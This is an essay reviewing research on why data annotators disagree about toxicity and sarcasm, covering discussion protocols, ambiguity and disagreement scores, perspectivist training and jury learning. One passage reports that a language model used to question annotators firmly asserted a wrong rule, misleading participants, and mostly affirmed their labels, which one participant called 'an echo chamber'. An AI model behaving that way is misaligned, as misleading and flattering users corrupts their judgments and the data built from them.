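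The conversations were more informative than the decisions. They showed that the technologists had sometimes set their screens to different scales, so the same signal looked different to each of them. Some recordings contained two stages of sleep, and the technologists disagreed about which was dominant. Three of the 30 disputes disappeared once the group settled a neighbouring recording. None of this concerns values, and a researcher could not have learned it from the labels.

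Reading a discussion can help people who had no part in it. In Schaekermann's doctoral thesis, *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity*, ten medical generalists diagnosed difficult cases more accurately after reading specialists' discussions of them. The generalists had nobody to please, so they presumably learned something from the arguments themselves.

To find out whether a discussion persuaded someone, researchers could pay everyone a fixed amount, wait a few weeks, and ask each worker privately to label the text again and give a reason. A worker who gave in only to finish the job will probably return to their old label. If a worker keeps the new label and can explain it, the discussion may have corrected a misunderstanding or changed their mind about what ought to count as toxic. Their reason would help to distinguish the two.

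### Arguing with a language model

Khadar's team replaced the other workers with a language model, Claude 3 Haiku. Each of 133 participants labelled one review and one relation sentence from the 2018 experiment, then discussed both with the model. The researchers had instructed it to ask Socratic questions without taking sides or using outside knowledge. Participants had to reply at least twice about each text, and could then keep or change their label. They received a flat payment, so they earned nothing extra by agreeing.

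Workers questioned by a model changed 24% of their relation labels but only 6% of their sarcasm labels. This would be expected if questioning corrects mistakes about a written rule more easily than it changes judgments that no rule covers. In the 2018 data, however, workers changed 8% of relation labels and 11% of sarcasm labels, counting some texts that they never discussed. The difference may arise because other workers can offer another reading of a joke, which a model that only asks questions is less likely to do.

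On relation sentences with an official answer, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 64.8%, though this is based on only 71 labels. Workers wrongly marked the relation as stated 16 times, down from 25, and correctly marked it as stated 17 times, down from 18. A model that simply made workers stricter would have led them to drop more of their correct answers.

Participants sometimes learned the wrong rule from the model. Its messages stated firmly that a sentence must state the relation outright, although the task allowed workers to infer it, and some participants changed their labels as a result. One praised the model for making the distinction clear. The discussion had created a misunderstanding, but to a researcher who looked only at the labels and the praise, it would have seemed to clear one up.

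The share of labels that participants were "very sure" of also rose, from 58% before the conversation to 85% after it. Some of this increase may have come from the model's approval of their labels, which was its most common type of message. One participant called the model "an echo chamber", while another found it so insistent that it seemed unable to accept their reasoning.

In some recent work, people value discussion for explaining a disagreement, even when it doesn't resolve it. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, describes discussion as a way to bring out context that a single label can't capture. In *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026), students labelled images of skin lesions, and most said that talking about their disagreements helped them understand why people label the same image differently. Most also accepted that personal interpretation plays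 a part, but several still asked for clearer guidelines and ways to calibrate their answers, apparently expecting better instructions to remove the inconsistency.

Other projects use discussion mainly to settle on a label. For *Sarc7* (2025), four trained annotators sorted 690 sarcastic lines of dialogue into seven types. When fewer than three of them agreed, they discussed the line and then took a majority vote. The label is the same whether the discussion persuaded the dissenters or the majority outvoted them, so anyone who wants to know why the annotators disagreed would need a record of the discussion.

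## When annotators discuss toxicity itself

Annotators may disagree about sarcasm because nobody has defined the word. This can happen with toxicity too, but annotators may also understand the definition and want a different one. Chen and Zhang (2023) set up such discussions among crowd workers in *Judgment Sieve*. The comment that divides Ana and Ben, "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol.", comes from that experiment, where one participant found it "just slightly toxic".

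Discussions are expensive, and they help little if the comment is unclear and nobody in the group has the missing context. Chen and Zhang therefore wanted to know in advance which comments annotators disagree about and which ones just leave them unsure. A yes-or-no label can't show this, because annotators may click "toxic" whether they are certain or torn.

### A range instead of a label

Each annotator saw a comment from a Wikipedia discussion page and a scale with five reference comments on it, spaced evenly from least to most toxic. Earlier annotators had rated these five consistently. The annotator first set the lowest rating they would accept for the new comment, then the highest.

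The ambiguity score of a comment is the average width of these ranges. If annotator $i$ accepts ratings from $l_i$ to $u_i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and there are $n$ annotators, then

$$M_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u_i - l_i)$$

The disagreement score depends on how much the ranges overlap. The share of annotator $i$'s range that lies inside annotator $j$'s is

$$O_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(\min(u_i,u_j)-\max(l_i,l_j),\,0\right)}{u_i-l_i}$$

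Wide ranges overlap more by chance, so Chen and Zhang subtract the overlap they would expect from a range in a random position, which they take to be the width of $j$'s range. They then add up the results for each annotator, average them and reverse the sign:

$$M_d = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\left[O_{ij}-(u_j-l_j)\right]$$

A positive score means that the ranges overlap less than expected, and a negative score means that they overlap more.

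Suppose Ana and Ben are fairly sure of their ratings but disagree, with Ben accepting ratings from 0.1 to 0.3 and Ana accepting ratings from 0.6 to 0.9. The widths are 0.2 and 0.3, so ambiguity, their average, is 0.25. The ranges don't overlap, which gives 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 for Ben and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for Ana. The disagreement score is the average of these with the sign reversed, or 0.25. Now suppose neither is sure how to rate a comment, so Ben accepts 0.1 to 0.8 and Ana accepts 0.2 to 0.9. Ambiguity is 0.70. Each range shares 0.6 of its 0.7 with the other, or about 0.86, and subtracting 0.70 leaves about 0.16, so the disagreement score is about −0.16.

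The correction for chance is only approximate. The expected overlap would equal the width of the other range if the scale were a circle, but on a scale with two ends, wide ranges have to overlap in the middle. Two ranges of width 0.7 placed at random between 0 and 1 share 0.6 on average, as much as Ana's and Ben's do. Their score of −0.16 is therefore about what chance would produce, although it looks like better agreement. The same calculation gives random ranges an average score of −0.17 if they are 0.5 wide and −0.07 if they are 0.3 wide. So if annotators narrow their ranges, the disagreement score can rise even though their positions are as random as before.

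The two scores also don't correspond neatly to kinds of disagreement. Ana may give a wide range because she can't tell what the writer meant, or because she understands the comment and is torn between protecting newcomers and tolerating bluntness. Annotators may give narrow ranges that are far apart because the comment is ambiguous and each of them has seen only one meaning. Chen and Zhang found something similar when they ran the same experiment on the similarity of word pairs. Annotators became less sure how similar "bank" and "money" are after seeing the sentence "He sat on the bank of the river". They had apparently been confident because the other meaning hadn't occurred to them.

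Ranges also show how severe each annotator thinks a comment is, but not how severe it must be for them to call it toxic. If Ana and Ben both place the comment between 0.3 and 0.4, the disagreement score will be low even if only Ana thinks the comment is bad enough to count as toxic.

### From a discussion to a guideline

Chen and Zhang recruited 20 people to discuss toxicity ratings. Participants first rated a comment alone, then joined one or two others in a chat room that displayed everyone's ranges on the same scale. They had to find out why their ratings differed and write a guideline that would prevent similar disagreements among later annotators. Anyone in the room could propose or edit the guideline, and nobody could leave until the group had written one.

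The instructions told participants that there was no single correct guideline. In their example, annotators compared the sizes of circular objects and disagreed about whether a thicker one was bigger. A guideline could count thickness as part of size or not, as long as it settled the question.

Chen and Zhang removed near-duplicates, tidied the wording and ended up with five new guidelines for toxicity, including "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic" and "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic."

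They then tested the guidelines with three groups of 25 annotators who had taken no part in the discussions. The first group saw only the comments, the second also saw the message that each comment replied to, and the third saw the comments together with the five guidelines. Each person rated 10 of the 50 comments, so every comment received five ranges from each group. The experiment therefore measures what happens when strangers follow a guideline that came out of a discussion, not whether the participants in the discussion came to agree.

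### Results from five comments

Seeing the earlier message reduced ambiguity by 25.7% on the 10% of comments that were most ambiguous without it. The guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% on the 10% that had been most disputed. Both changes were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

Each of these results comes from a tenth of the 50 comments, or five comments and 25 ranges per group. With so few comments, the low p-values presumably depend on counting each annotator's range as separate evidence. These p-values give little assurance that the guidelines would help with other disputed comments.

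The drop in disagreement may also have little to do with the guidelines. A comment can get a high disagreement score partly because the five people who rated it happened to differ a lot. Even if all 50 comments were equally disputed, some would score higher than others by chance, and if five new people rated only those comments, their scores would tend to fall towards the average.

The group that saw the earlier messages provides a partial check. These annotators also rated the five most disputed comments afresh, without guidelines, so chance should have lowered their disagreement too. Their disagreement was not significantly lower than in the original ratings. However, Chen and Zhang tested every pair of groups, and the only significant difference they report for these comments is between the guidelines group and the original ratings. They therefore didn't show that the guidelines reduced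 disagreement more than the earlier messages did, which would help to rule out chance. The extra context may itself affect disagreement, so this group is not a neutral control.

The results for all 50 comments add to the doubt. Average disagreement was slightly, though not significantly, higher with the guidelines than without them, so if it fell on the five most disputed comments, it must have risen on the other 45 taken together. Repeating the measurement without changing anything would produce much the same pattern, with high scores falling, low scores rising and the average staying about the same. Alternatively, the guidelines may have helped with some disputes and caused confusion elsewhere. Chen and Zhang favour this kind of explanation, noting that some of the guidelines are narrow and others vague when context is limited.

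A fourth group that rated the comments with neither guidelines nor context would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a similar check on ratings of how subjective a text is. The annotators re-rated 220 texts for which one person's score had differed from the average of the other two by more than 50 points. The researchers mixed in 30 texts with smaller differences and didn't tell the annotators that they had disagreed on most of the texts. Nobody discussed the texts between rounds, so any increase in agreement would show how much disagreement disappears by itself.

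The finding about ambiguity is more secure, because context significantly reduced ambiguity across all 50 comments, not only the five with extreme scores. But giving context for every comment also raised average disagreement by 3.54%. Chen and Zhang suggest that context brought out different ideas of what toxicity means, which is plausible. Before reading the thread, Ana and Ben might each accept almost any rating. Once they see that the writer is brushing off a stranger, Ana might settle on 0.7 and Ben on 0.2. However, the evidence for this increase is weak, because the p-value of 0.026 misses the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance. Annotators also gave narrower ranges when they had context, which could produce a small rise in measured disagreement because the correction for chance is imperfect.

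Chen and Zhang also simulated a mixed approach, which used context for the most ambiguous tenth of comments and guidelines for the most disputed comments among the rest. For toxicity, average ambiguity fell by 6.4% and disagreement barely changed, but neither result was significant. They think disagreements about toxicity may be harder to resolve than disagreements about whether two words are similar.

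### Correcting a mistake or picking a winner

Suppose the guidelines did reduce disagreement. The guideline on condescension supports Ana's view of the "google" comment. If Ben follows it, he will raise his rating, and his range will overlap more with Ana's.

This would correct a misunderstanding only if the original task already required annotators to count condescension and Ben had missed that. The discussions can't have established this, because the participants knew no more than Ben about what the researchers wanted. They also knew that the opposite guideline would have been acceptable. At most, the rule they wrote filled a gap in the existing one.

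They may have filled it in a way that everybody liked. Perhaps Ben had never thought about condescension and agreed as soon as Ana mentioned it. Or he may have let Ana write the guideline because he couldn't leave the room without one. Participants earned $20 for an hour that included ten discussions, so they had a reason not to spend long on one comment. The guideline would have the same wording in both cases. Chen and Zhang don't report asking participants whether they thought their guidelines were right.

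Researchers could test a guideline against its opposite by telling a random half of new annotators that condescending comments are toxic, and the other half that they are acceptable unless they contain an insult. If disagreement falls equally in both halves, annotators can follow either rule, and the fall is not evidence that one side in the original discussion was mistaken. If one rule reduces disagreement much more, the other may conflict with many annotators' ideas of toxicity, or may just be harder to apply.

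Some disputes would remain under either rule. An annotator still has to decide whether a remark is condescending, and people who disagree about the tone of "lol" will probably disagree about that too. The guideline about policies has a similar problem, since a comment that calls a policy idiotic may be aimed at the people who support it.

### Small teams that review their own labels

Most datasets contain no record of discussion. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that used a simple majority vote, 27 that brought in more annotators and only 8 that settled disagreements in meetings. Even in those 8, the published label usually wouldn't show why people had disagreed.

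Schouten and colleagues did record the reasons in their review of 47 English comments from ToxiREX, mentioned earlier. The annotators had described what each comment implied by answering a series of questions, such as who its target was and whether it criticised their behaviour or their character. The review had three stages:

1. Each annotator reread their own answers alongside the others', corrected errors and chose an explanation for every remaining difference.
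2. The team agreed on one explanation for each difference, partly by majority vote and partly by discussion.
3. They compared the complete descriptions of what each comment implied, because the answers to separate questions often made sense only together.

Differences between annotators' answers had five possible explanations. An annotator might have made an error. The answers might all be true at once. A difference might result from an earlier one, in which case the team didn't count it. The annotators might have different perspectives but accept each other's answers as valid readings. Finally, the conflict might be irreducible, which usually meant that one annotator rejected another's interpretation outright.

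The table shows the results for the complete descriptions. The numbers of comments follow from the published percentages.

| Outcome of the review | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical answers from the start | 2 | 4% |
| Error only | 3 | 6% |
| Compatible answers, sometimes with errors | 15 | 32% |
| Different perspectives, sometimes with either of the above | 17 | 36% |
| Irreducible conflict, sometimes with any of the above | 10 | 21% |

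The annotators had no real conflict about 20 of the 47 comments (43%), compared with at least 72% on each separate question. The overall figure is lower because a conflict on any one question makes the complete descriptions incompatible.

Even the irreducible conflicts were not necessarily about values. One comment equated Antifa with the Proud Boys, a far-right group, and proposed putting them in the same jail cell to "fight it out". One annotator thought the writer wished harm on Antifa in particular, another on both groups, and a third thought the writer was criticising how both behave. They disagreed about what the writer meant, and nobody had asked them whether writing such a comment is acceptable.

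The shares in the table don't apply to disputes about toxicity, because the team reviewed only comments whose toxicity they already agreed on. The method would work for such disputes if a team looking for value disagreement kept each annotator's own explanation, because in the second stage a majority could decide that a difference was a matter of perspective even if the third person thought the others were plainly wrong.

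### "No consensus" and "Cannot say"

In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) reviewed disagreements about toxicity in 1,954 short audio clips in English and Spanish. Three of the researchers labelled the clips in each language, choosing "Yes", "No" or "Cannot say", and they met often to discuss problem cases and refine the guidelines.

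All three annotators agreed on 66% of the clips, two of the three agreed on another 32%, and all three differed on the remaining 2%. Each annotator then independently reviewed the majority labels and flagged those they disagreed with. The group discussed the flagged clips and the three-way splits, and the person who had flagged a clip presented their case first.

Annotators disagreed on about a third of the clips, but only 7% were flagged, so in most of these cases the outvoted annotator let the majority's label stand. Some presumably realised they had made a mistake. Others may have found both labels defensible, or not thought the clip worth a meeting. Asking them a short question, such as "Was your label a mistake?", would have distinguished these cases with little extra effort.

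The final labels separate two outcomes that a majority vote would hide. After the discussions, 40 clips were labeled "cannot say", which means the annotators agreed that nobody could determine whether the clip was toxic. Another 8 were labeled "no consensus" because the annotators couldn't agree on an answer.

The "Cannot say" label corresponds fairly well to ambiguous comments. In one clip, a speaker says "you fuckers", and the annotators couldn't tell whether it was a joke. Clips lasted only two to eight seconds, which probably made such cases more common. Some cases also resulted from the guidelines. Annotators weren't supposed to guess a speaker's identity, so they couldn't say whether a racial slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed was an insult. Under a different rule, they might have given the same clip a definite label.

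The published examples don't support reading "No consensus" as value disagreement. The paper's text and its table of examples name different clips as the one without a consensus. In one, the annotators didn't know what the speaker meant by a "monster" in the Middle East. In the other, a speaker talks of killing an enemy and making his people servants, and it is unclear whether the speaker is reading a passage aloud. Both problems concern what was happening in the recording. If one annotator is fairly sure that the second clip is a reading and another is fairly sure that it is a threat, they will fail to reach a consensus even if they have the same values.

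The low number of deadlocks is also weak evidence of how often the public would disagree, because the annotators were colleagues who had refined the guidelines together. Bell and colleagues warn that projects in which crowd workers label each clip once may dismiss the same subtleties as noise.

### What resolved disagreements leave out

In more recent projects, the reasons for a disagreement are easily lost once a team has its final labels. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample, settled 21 by discussion and left the other 10 to a third annotator. The discussions also led them to refine the guidelines, so some of the 21 disputes probably came from gaps in those guidelines. In two other samples, the third annotator decided all 283 disagreements without a discussion.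 Most of the disputes concerned rude, intolerant or threatening posts, which the paper attributes to those categories being more subjective. That may be right, but the third annotator's decision doesn't show whether the first two had different values.

A team can also raise agreement by selecting annotators who already agree. *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025) reports that three annotators discussed their disagreements about 50 sentences from reviews of scientific papers, after which Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.55 to 0.63. The researchers then picked the two annotators who agreed most, with a kappa of 0.83, to label 300 more sentences. They included only sentences with full agreement in the final test set. If the third annotator had a different view of how harsh a review may be, the labels for those 300 sentences do not reflect it.

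Annotators who discuss their labels at length may also come to share an understanding that never reaches the written guidelines. For *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators revised their guidelines over several rounds of discussion. When a new person joined in the third round, exact agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may have misunderstood guidelines that made sense only to people who had been in the earlier discussions, or may have had a lower threshold or a different view of stigma. Chen and Zhang avoided part of this problem by testing their guidelines on strangers who had only the written text.

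Mental health experts have had similar difficulties with AI safety labels. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), three clinicians read chatbot conversations about adolescent mental health and judged whether each safety criterion applied and, if it did, whether the chatbot had met it. Two calibration sessions helped, but alpha among the three was still only 0.55. The paper attributes this to real differences in clinical judgment about when a criterion applies. Clinicians could differ on that because they read the conversation differently, read the criterion differently, or disagree about whether intervening at that point would do the patient more harm than good. Only the third reason is close to a value disagreement, and even that may come from different factual beliefs about what helps patients.

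The procedure in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) is better suited to finding out. Three psychiatrists discussed their differences on practice examples in a 90-minute session. They then rated 360 chatbot responses alone, without knowing which model had written them. Afterwards, each explained in a 45- to 60-minute interview how they had reached their ratings, what had made them uncertain and which clinical framework they used. The paper concedes that more calibration might have improved "surface-level consistency", but experts can learn to give matching scores without changing their minds about what good care is.

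Some researchers use discussion mainly to learn how annotators think. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators of ableist speech consulted one another so that the researchers could see how each understood the labels. The researchers wanted to find out why annotators disagreed and to avoid settling disagreements by majority vote.

Unlike hired annotators, volunteer moderators usually write the rules they apply. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi et al., 2024) cites interviews in which moderators described consulting each other about hard cases. These conversations sometimes revealed different ideas of how a rule should work, or even different core values. Consultation is useful because moderators often disagree; two earlier studies found disagreement on 13% and 23% of comments. Moderators who discover a gap in a rule can fill it themselves, whereas crowd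 workers can only guess what the researchers would decide. If moderators still disagree after filling the gap, their dispute is more likely to be about what the rule should be.

Koshy and colleagues designed a system that predicts which cases will divide a team and sends those cases to a panel. In one version, moderators can't see how others voted until they have voted. The same precaution would help in annotation projects, because an opinion recorded before the discussion can't result from pressure during it.

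### Questions to put to annotators

These projects suggest six questions that would help a discussion to distinguish the kinds of disagreement. Annotators should answer the first three alone, before they see anyone else's label:

1. *What is the writer doing in this comment, and how sure are you?* If Ana writes "sneering at a stranger" and Ben writes "teasing a friend", the comment is ambiguous, even if both are certain.
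2. *What does the guideline say about comments like this?* Different answers point to a misunderstanding or a gap. The researchers have to decide which, because they know what the guideline specifies.
3. *What should the guideline say about them?* Magdy and colleagues showed that annotators can apply a rule to a post and still reject the result, so this needs a separate answer.

They should answer the rest alone after the discussion:

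4. *Which of your answers would you change, and why?* "I misread a word" indicates a slip, and "I thought only swearing counted" indicates a misunderstanding. "I hadn't considered what this does to newcomers" suggests that the person has changed their mind about what ought to count. "The others seemed sure" suggests that they gave in.
5. *Could a careful person give the other label?* An annotator who says yes should say whether that person would be reading the comment differently, reading the guideline differently or applying different standards.
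6. *What would settle the matter?* If the answer is the rest of the thread, the problem is missing context. If it is a decision by the researchers, the problem is a gap. If Ben says that no further information or ruling would make him think condescension should count, the disagreement is probably about values.

Suppose Ana and Ben both write that the comment brushes off a stranger, and both say that the guideline doesn't mention condescension. Ana wants it to count and Ben doesn't, and neither changes their mind after they talk. The researchers have found both a gap in the guideline and a value disagreement. They can close the gap by choosing a rule, and the two labels will probably match from then on, but Ana and Ben will still answer the third question differently.

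Annotators should get a flat payment and be able to end a discussion without agreeing on an answer. The researchers should also collect new labels for some disputed comments that nobody discusses, so that they can subtract the changes that would have happened anyway.

Even honest annotators will give some wrong answers because, as Oesterling and colleagues warn, people may make up a reason after the fact. Researchers can check a stated reason against new labels. If Ben says he found the comment harmless because he took it for teasing, they can show him the same words in a thread where the writer is clearly sneering at a stranger. If he now calls it toxic, the new label supports his explanation. If he still calls it harmless, the "lol" was probably not what he and Ana disagreed about.

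## What to do with disagreement that remains

Suppose a forum asks ten annotators about the comment "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol." They have read the thread, corrected their mistakes and agreed that the forum's guideline doesn't mention condescension. The forum then asks whether such comments should count as toxic. Six annotators agree with Ana that they should, and four agree with Ben that they shouldn't.

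The forum still has to hide the comment or leave it up. It could choose a rule and have all ten annotators apply it, or it could keep both answers and train a classifier to represent them. It could also give more weight to the judgments of the newcomers who receive such replies.

### Applying one policy

The main argument for a single policy is that people need to know what will get their comments removed. If the forum hides one condescending reply and leaves up the next because different annotators judged them, Ben can't tell what he may write, and Ana can't count on being protected from condescending replies. Chen and Zhang note that users' trust in large platforms depends heavily on consistent and transparent moderation. On this view, someone with authority should decide whether condescension counts as toxic, and annotators should apply that decision even if they disagree with it. All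 ten labels would then match, and a classifier could learn the rule from them.

Critics can object that whoever has the authority may decide badly, and that the matching labels will hide how many people disagree. Defenders can reply that a majority vote also imposes a standard, but one that nobody wrote down or has to defend. Ben can at least argue with a written rule. This reply works only if the forum publishes the rule and listens to objections. It could collect them with little extra work by asking annotators the two questions from Magdy's study, whether a post breaks the rule and whether the platform should remove it. The forum could train its classifier on the first answer and use the second to decide which rules to reconsider.

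Written rules also leave gaps. *Case law grounding*, the method that Chen and Zhang tested with Reddit members and demographic groups, fills them with past decisions:

1. Software retrieves past comments that are close in meaning to the new one. In the experiment it retrieved 15.
2. A person or a language model marks the ones similar enough to serve as precedents.
3. The decision on the new comment follows from the decisions on those precedents.

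Suppose a moderator marks four past replies as precedents for the "google" comment, and the forum hid three of them. The forum would hide this one too, even if the moderator would have left it up. The six-to-four split doesn't directly affect this decision, though similar splits may have shaped the earlier ones.

In four of the five groups, using precedents instead of written rules raised agreement with the group's recorded judgments by 16 to 23 percentage points when people chose the precedents, and by 21 to 33 points when a language model chose them. The exception was the Reddit community AmItheAsshole, whose moderators tend to be lenient in ambiguous cases. Chen and Zhang suspect that this leniency left less room for precedents to help.

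These gains are large, but a method that reproduces a group's standard will reproduce a bad standard as accurately as a good one. Precedents can also preserve mistakes. If a moderator once mistook a friendly joke for an insult, similar jokes will keep being removed until somebody overturns the decision.

### Keeping every label

Perspectivists reject the assumption that every comment has one correct label. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile distinguish weak and strong versions of this position. In the weak version, researchers gather many people's views but may still combine them into one label by vote or discussion. In the strong version, they keep all the labels and use them to train and test classifiers.

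A strong argument against majority labels is that they can misrepresent nearly every annotator. In one example, 13 experts diagnosed 427 medical images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. A classifier trained on the majority's labels would learn a standard that no expert had applied. With forum comments, the effect could be more uneven, because the same minority of annotators may be outvoted every time a blunt comment is labeled.

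The main objection is that some unusual labels are wrong. Cabitza and colleagues accept this, and list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem. *Beyond Consensus* warns that recorded disagreement may mix real differences in perspective with confusion and fatigue. Perspectivists can answer that majority voting doesn't solve the problem either, and makes it harder to solve later. If Ben turns out to have misread the rule, a team that kept his labels can correct them, but a team that kept only the majority's labels can't tell how he voted. This is a good reason to store every label, but a weaker reason to train on all of them.

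The simplest way to train on all of them is to use the proportions. A classifier outputs a probability $p$ that a comment is toxic, and training adjusts it to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. For the forum's comment, the penalty is

$$L(p) = -0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$$

The penalty is lowest where $0.6/p = 0.4/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.6$. With a majority label it would be just $-\log p$, which keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1, so training would push the classifier towards certainty. Putting ten copies of the comment in the training data, six labelled toxic and four not, has the same effect as using the proportions.

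A prediction of 60% describes the annotators better than one of 100%, but the forum still has to decide whether to hide the comment. It would hide the comment with a cut-off of 50% and leave it up with one of 70%, so choosing the cut-off is a policy decision. The forum could also send such comments to a moderator. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests predicting which texts people will dispute, so that experts can review those first.

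Researchers can instead predict each annotator's label separately. Some systems share one text model among all annotators but give each person a separate final layer. Others describe each annotator by a list of numbers learned from their labels, which suits projects where thousands of people each label a few comments. For the "google" comment, either kind of system should predict "toxic" for Ana and "not toxic" for Ben.

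Individual labels are still hard to predict when there are many annotators. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report the results of a competition on four datasets. In the one most like ordinary crowd work, 506 people had judged whether replies on Twitter and Reddit were ironic. The best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, while always giving the most common answer got 31.6% wrong. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave language models examples of each annotator's earlier labels and concluded that this predicts individual labels effectively, but they still got 30.0% of the irony labels wrong.

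The best system's predictions of the overall split on irony were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that gave every reply the same split. Part of this error is unavoidable, because only about five people labelled each reply. If 60% of a population would call a comment toxic, a prediction of 60% will still differ from the share in a random panel of five by about 17 points on average.

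Systems did better on sarcasm ratings, where the best one had an average error of 16% of the scale, against 24% for the baseline. The winning team found that annotators' earlier labels improved its predictions a lot, while their demographics hardly helped, though nationality and ethnicity did improve the predictions of another team's smaller model. The competition included no toxicity data. It tested only annotators whose earlier labels were available to the systems, so predictions for new annotators would probably be worse.

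### Giving some people more say

Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) argue in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* that the people a comment targets may deserve more weight, either because they understand it better or because they have more at stake. If outsiders miss a coded insult, explaining it may be enough to change their labels. The second reason still applies when everyone understands the comment, so it is the one that matters for disagreement about values. For example, Ben loses little if the forum tolerates brusque replies, but a newcomer may stop asking questions.

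Critics of giving extra weight to a targeted group's labels can object that people who write comments also have something at stake, and that members of the group often disagree among themselves. Supporters can reply that equal votes aren't neutral either, because they give most of the influence to whichever group supplied most of the annotators. This doesn't settle how much extra weight anyone should get, but it does mean that a platform that counts every vote equally is still choosing how to weight them.

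*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets whoever deploys a classifier make that choice openly. Its system, trained on Kumar's survey data, predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. A moderator specifies the make-up of a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries with that make-up, averages the predicted ratings within each and reports the median of those averages. The moderator can specify different juries for different topics.

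Suppose five of the forum's ten annotators are newcomers, four of whom call the "google" comment toxic, and five are regulars, two of whom do. If the system predicts votes in the same proportions, the result depends on who sits on the jury:

| Whose votes count | Expected share saying "toxic" |
|---|---|
| Newcomers and regulars equally | 60% |
| Ten regulars and two newcomers | 47% |
| Four regulars and eight newcomers | 67% |
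| Newcomers only | 80% |

The forum could reach either verdict without anyone changing their mind.

Gupta and colleagues apply a similar idea to groups. If $f_a$ is the predicted probability that members of group $a$ would call a comment toxic, and $\pi_a$ is that group's weight, the combined prediction is

$$\hat{p} = \sum_a \pi_a f_a$$

The weights add up to 1 and can change with the target of the comment. In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues gave the targeted group a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, as in the last row of the table. They used racial groups, so their system would have no obvious target for the "google" comment.

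To test jury learning, Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. The changes tended to affect divisive comments, on which two random annotators disagreed 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

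However, the test changed both the model and the jury. The jury system also predicted average ratings better than the standard classifier for an ordinary mix of annotators, so some decisions might have changed with any jury. Running the system with a jury that matched the dataset would have shown how many.

The system's average error in predicting an individual's rating, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 0.61. The error was 0.90 for the standard classifier and 0.81 for a version that used annotators' groups but not their individual histories. Most of the improvement therefore came from the individual histories, which is a reason to be wary of using a group's average to represent its members.

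Gupta's system reached an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.55 and 0.49 for two earlier methods. F1 balances missed toxic posts against false alarms, and 1 is perfect. The system caught 70% of toxic posts targeting Black people but only 53% of those targeting Asian people, a smaller gap than with the earlier methods. F1 fell to 0.59 when software had to predict whom a post targeted. These scores measure how well the system predicts labels, so they can't show whose labels should count.

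Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They also worry that platforms could use juries to avoid taking a position and then blame the jury for unpopular decisions. They recommend publishing each jury's make-up so that people can challenge it, which would give jury learning some of the openness that defenders of a written rule want.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

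All these methods can go wrong if a team misjudges why its annotators disagreed. Some people who disagree about toxicity have made a mistake, although Gordon contrasts toxicity with image labeling on this point in Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022), an article about jury learning. He says that people who disagree about whether a picture shows a cat have often made a mistake, whereas they genuinely disagree about what is toxic.

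Suppose the forum's guideline does cover condescension, and the four annotators who answered "not toxic" thought that only swear words count. If someone explained the guideline to them, all ten would label the comment toxic. A team that keeps the four labels as a perspective will train its classifier to predict that 60% of annotators find the comment toxic, and a forum with a cut-off of 70% will leave it up. Modelling each annotator separately could do more damage, because the model would learn the swear-word rule from these four and apply it to their predicted labels for every new comment. A jury might then include several people who hold that rule. Collecting more labels from the same four people would only make the model reproduce their mistake more accurately.

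A proposal by Oesterling and colleagues carries this risk. They suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the rules that predict the majority's labels, so that a model flags content that any of these groups considers unsafe. But some of their annotators had judged the whole conversation instead of only the chatbot's reply. If that mistake were common in one group, the combined rules would flag harmless replies to hostile users. The added rules can only make a model stricter, so they also can't represent a group that accepts an in-joke that outsiders find offensive.

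Now suppose the forum asked for personal judgments, and the four annotators understood the comment perfectly but think adults should put up with condescension. If the team treats their labels as errors, it may retrain the four, drop them for failing test questions, or let the majority overrule them. The classifier then learns to predict nearly 100%, agreement rises, and the project appears to have improved. But the team has given the four no reason to change their minds, and anyone who sees only the final labels can't tell that they objected. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe even though the overall majority had marked them safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would not reflect those objections.

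If the task was to apply the forum's rule, the team is right to correct labels that don't follow it, whatever the annotators' values. It should still record any objections to the rule so that the forum can consider them when it next revises the rule.

Teams should keep the original labels, along with the version of the guideline each annotator saw, even when they train a classifier on a single policy, because a misunderstanding left in the data is usually easier to fix than the deletion of a view. If a team discovers the swear-word mistake, it can explain the rule, collect new labels and retrain the classifier, although it can't undo the decisions the forum has already made. But if it has overwritten the four annotators' labels, it can't recover them, and with agreement so high, it has little reason to look for a problem.
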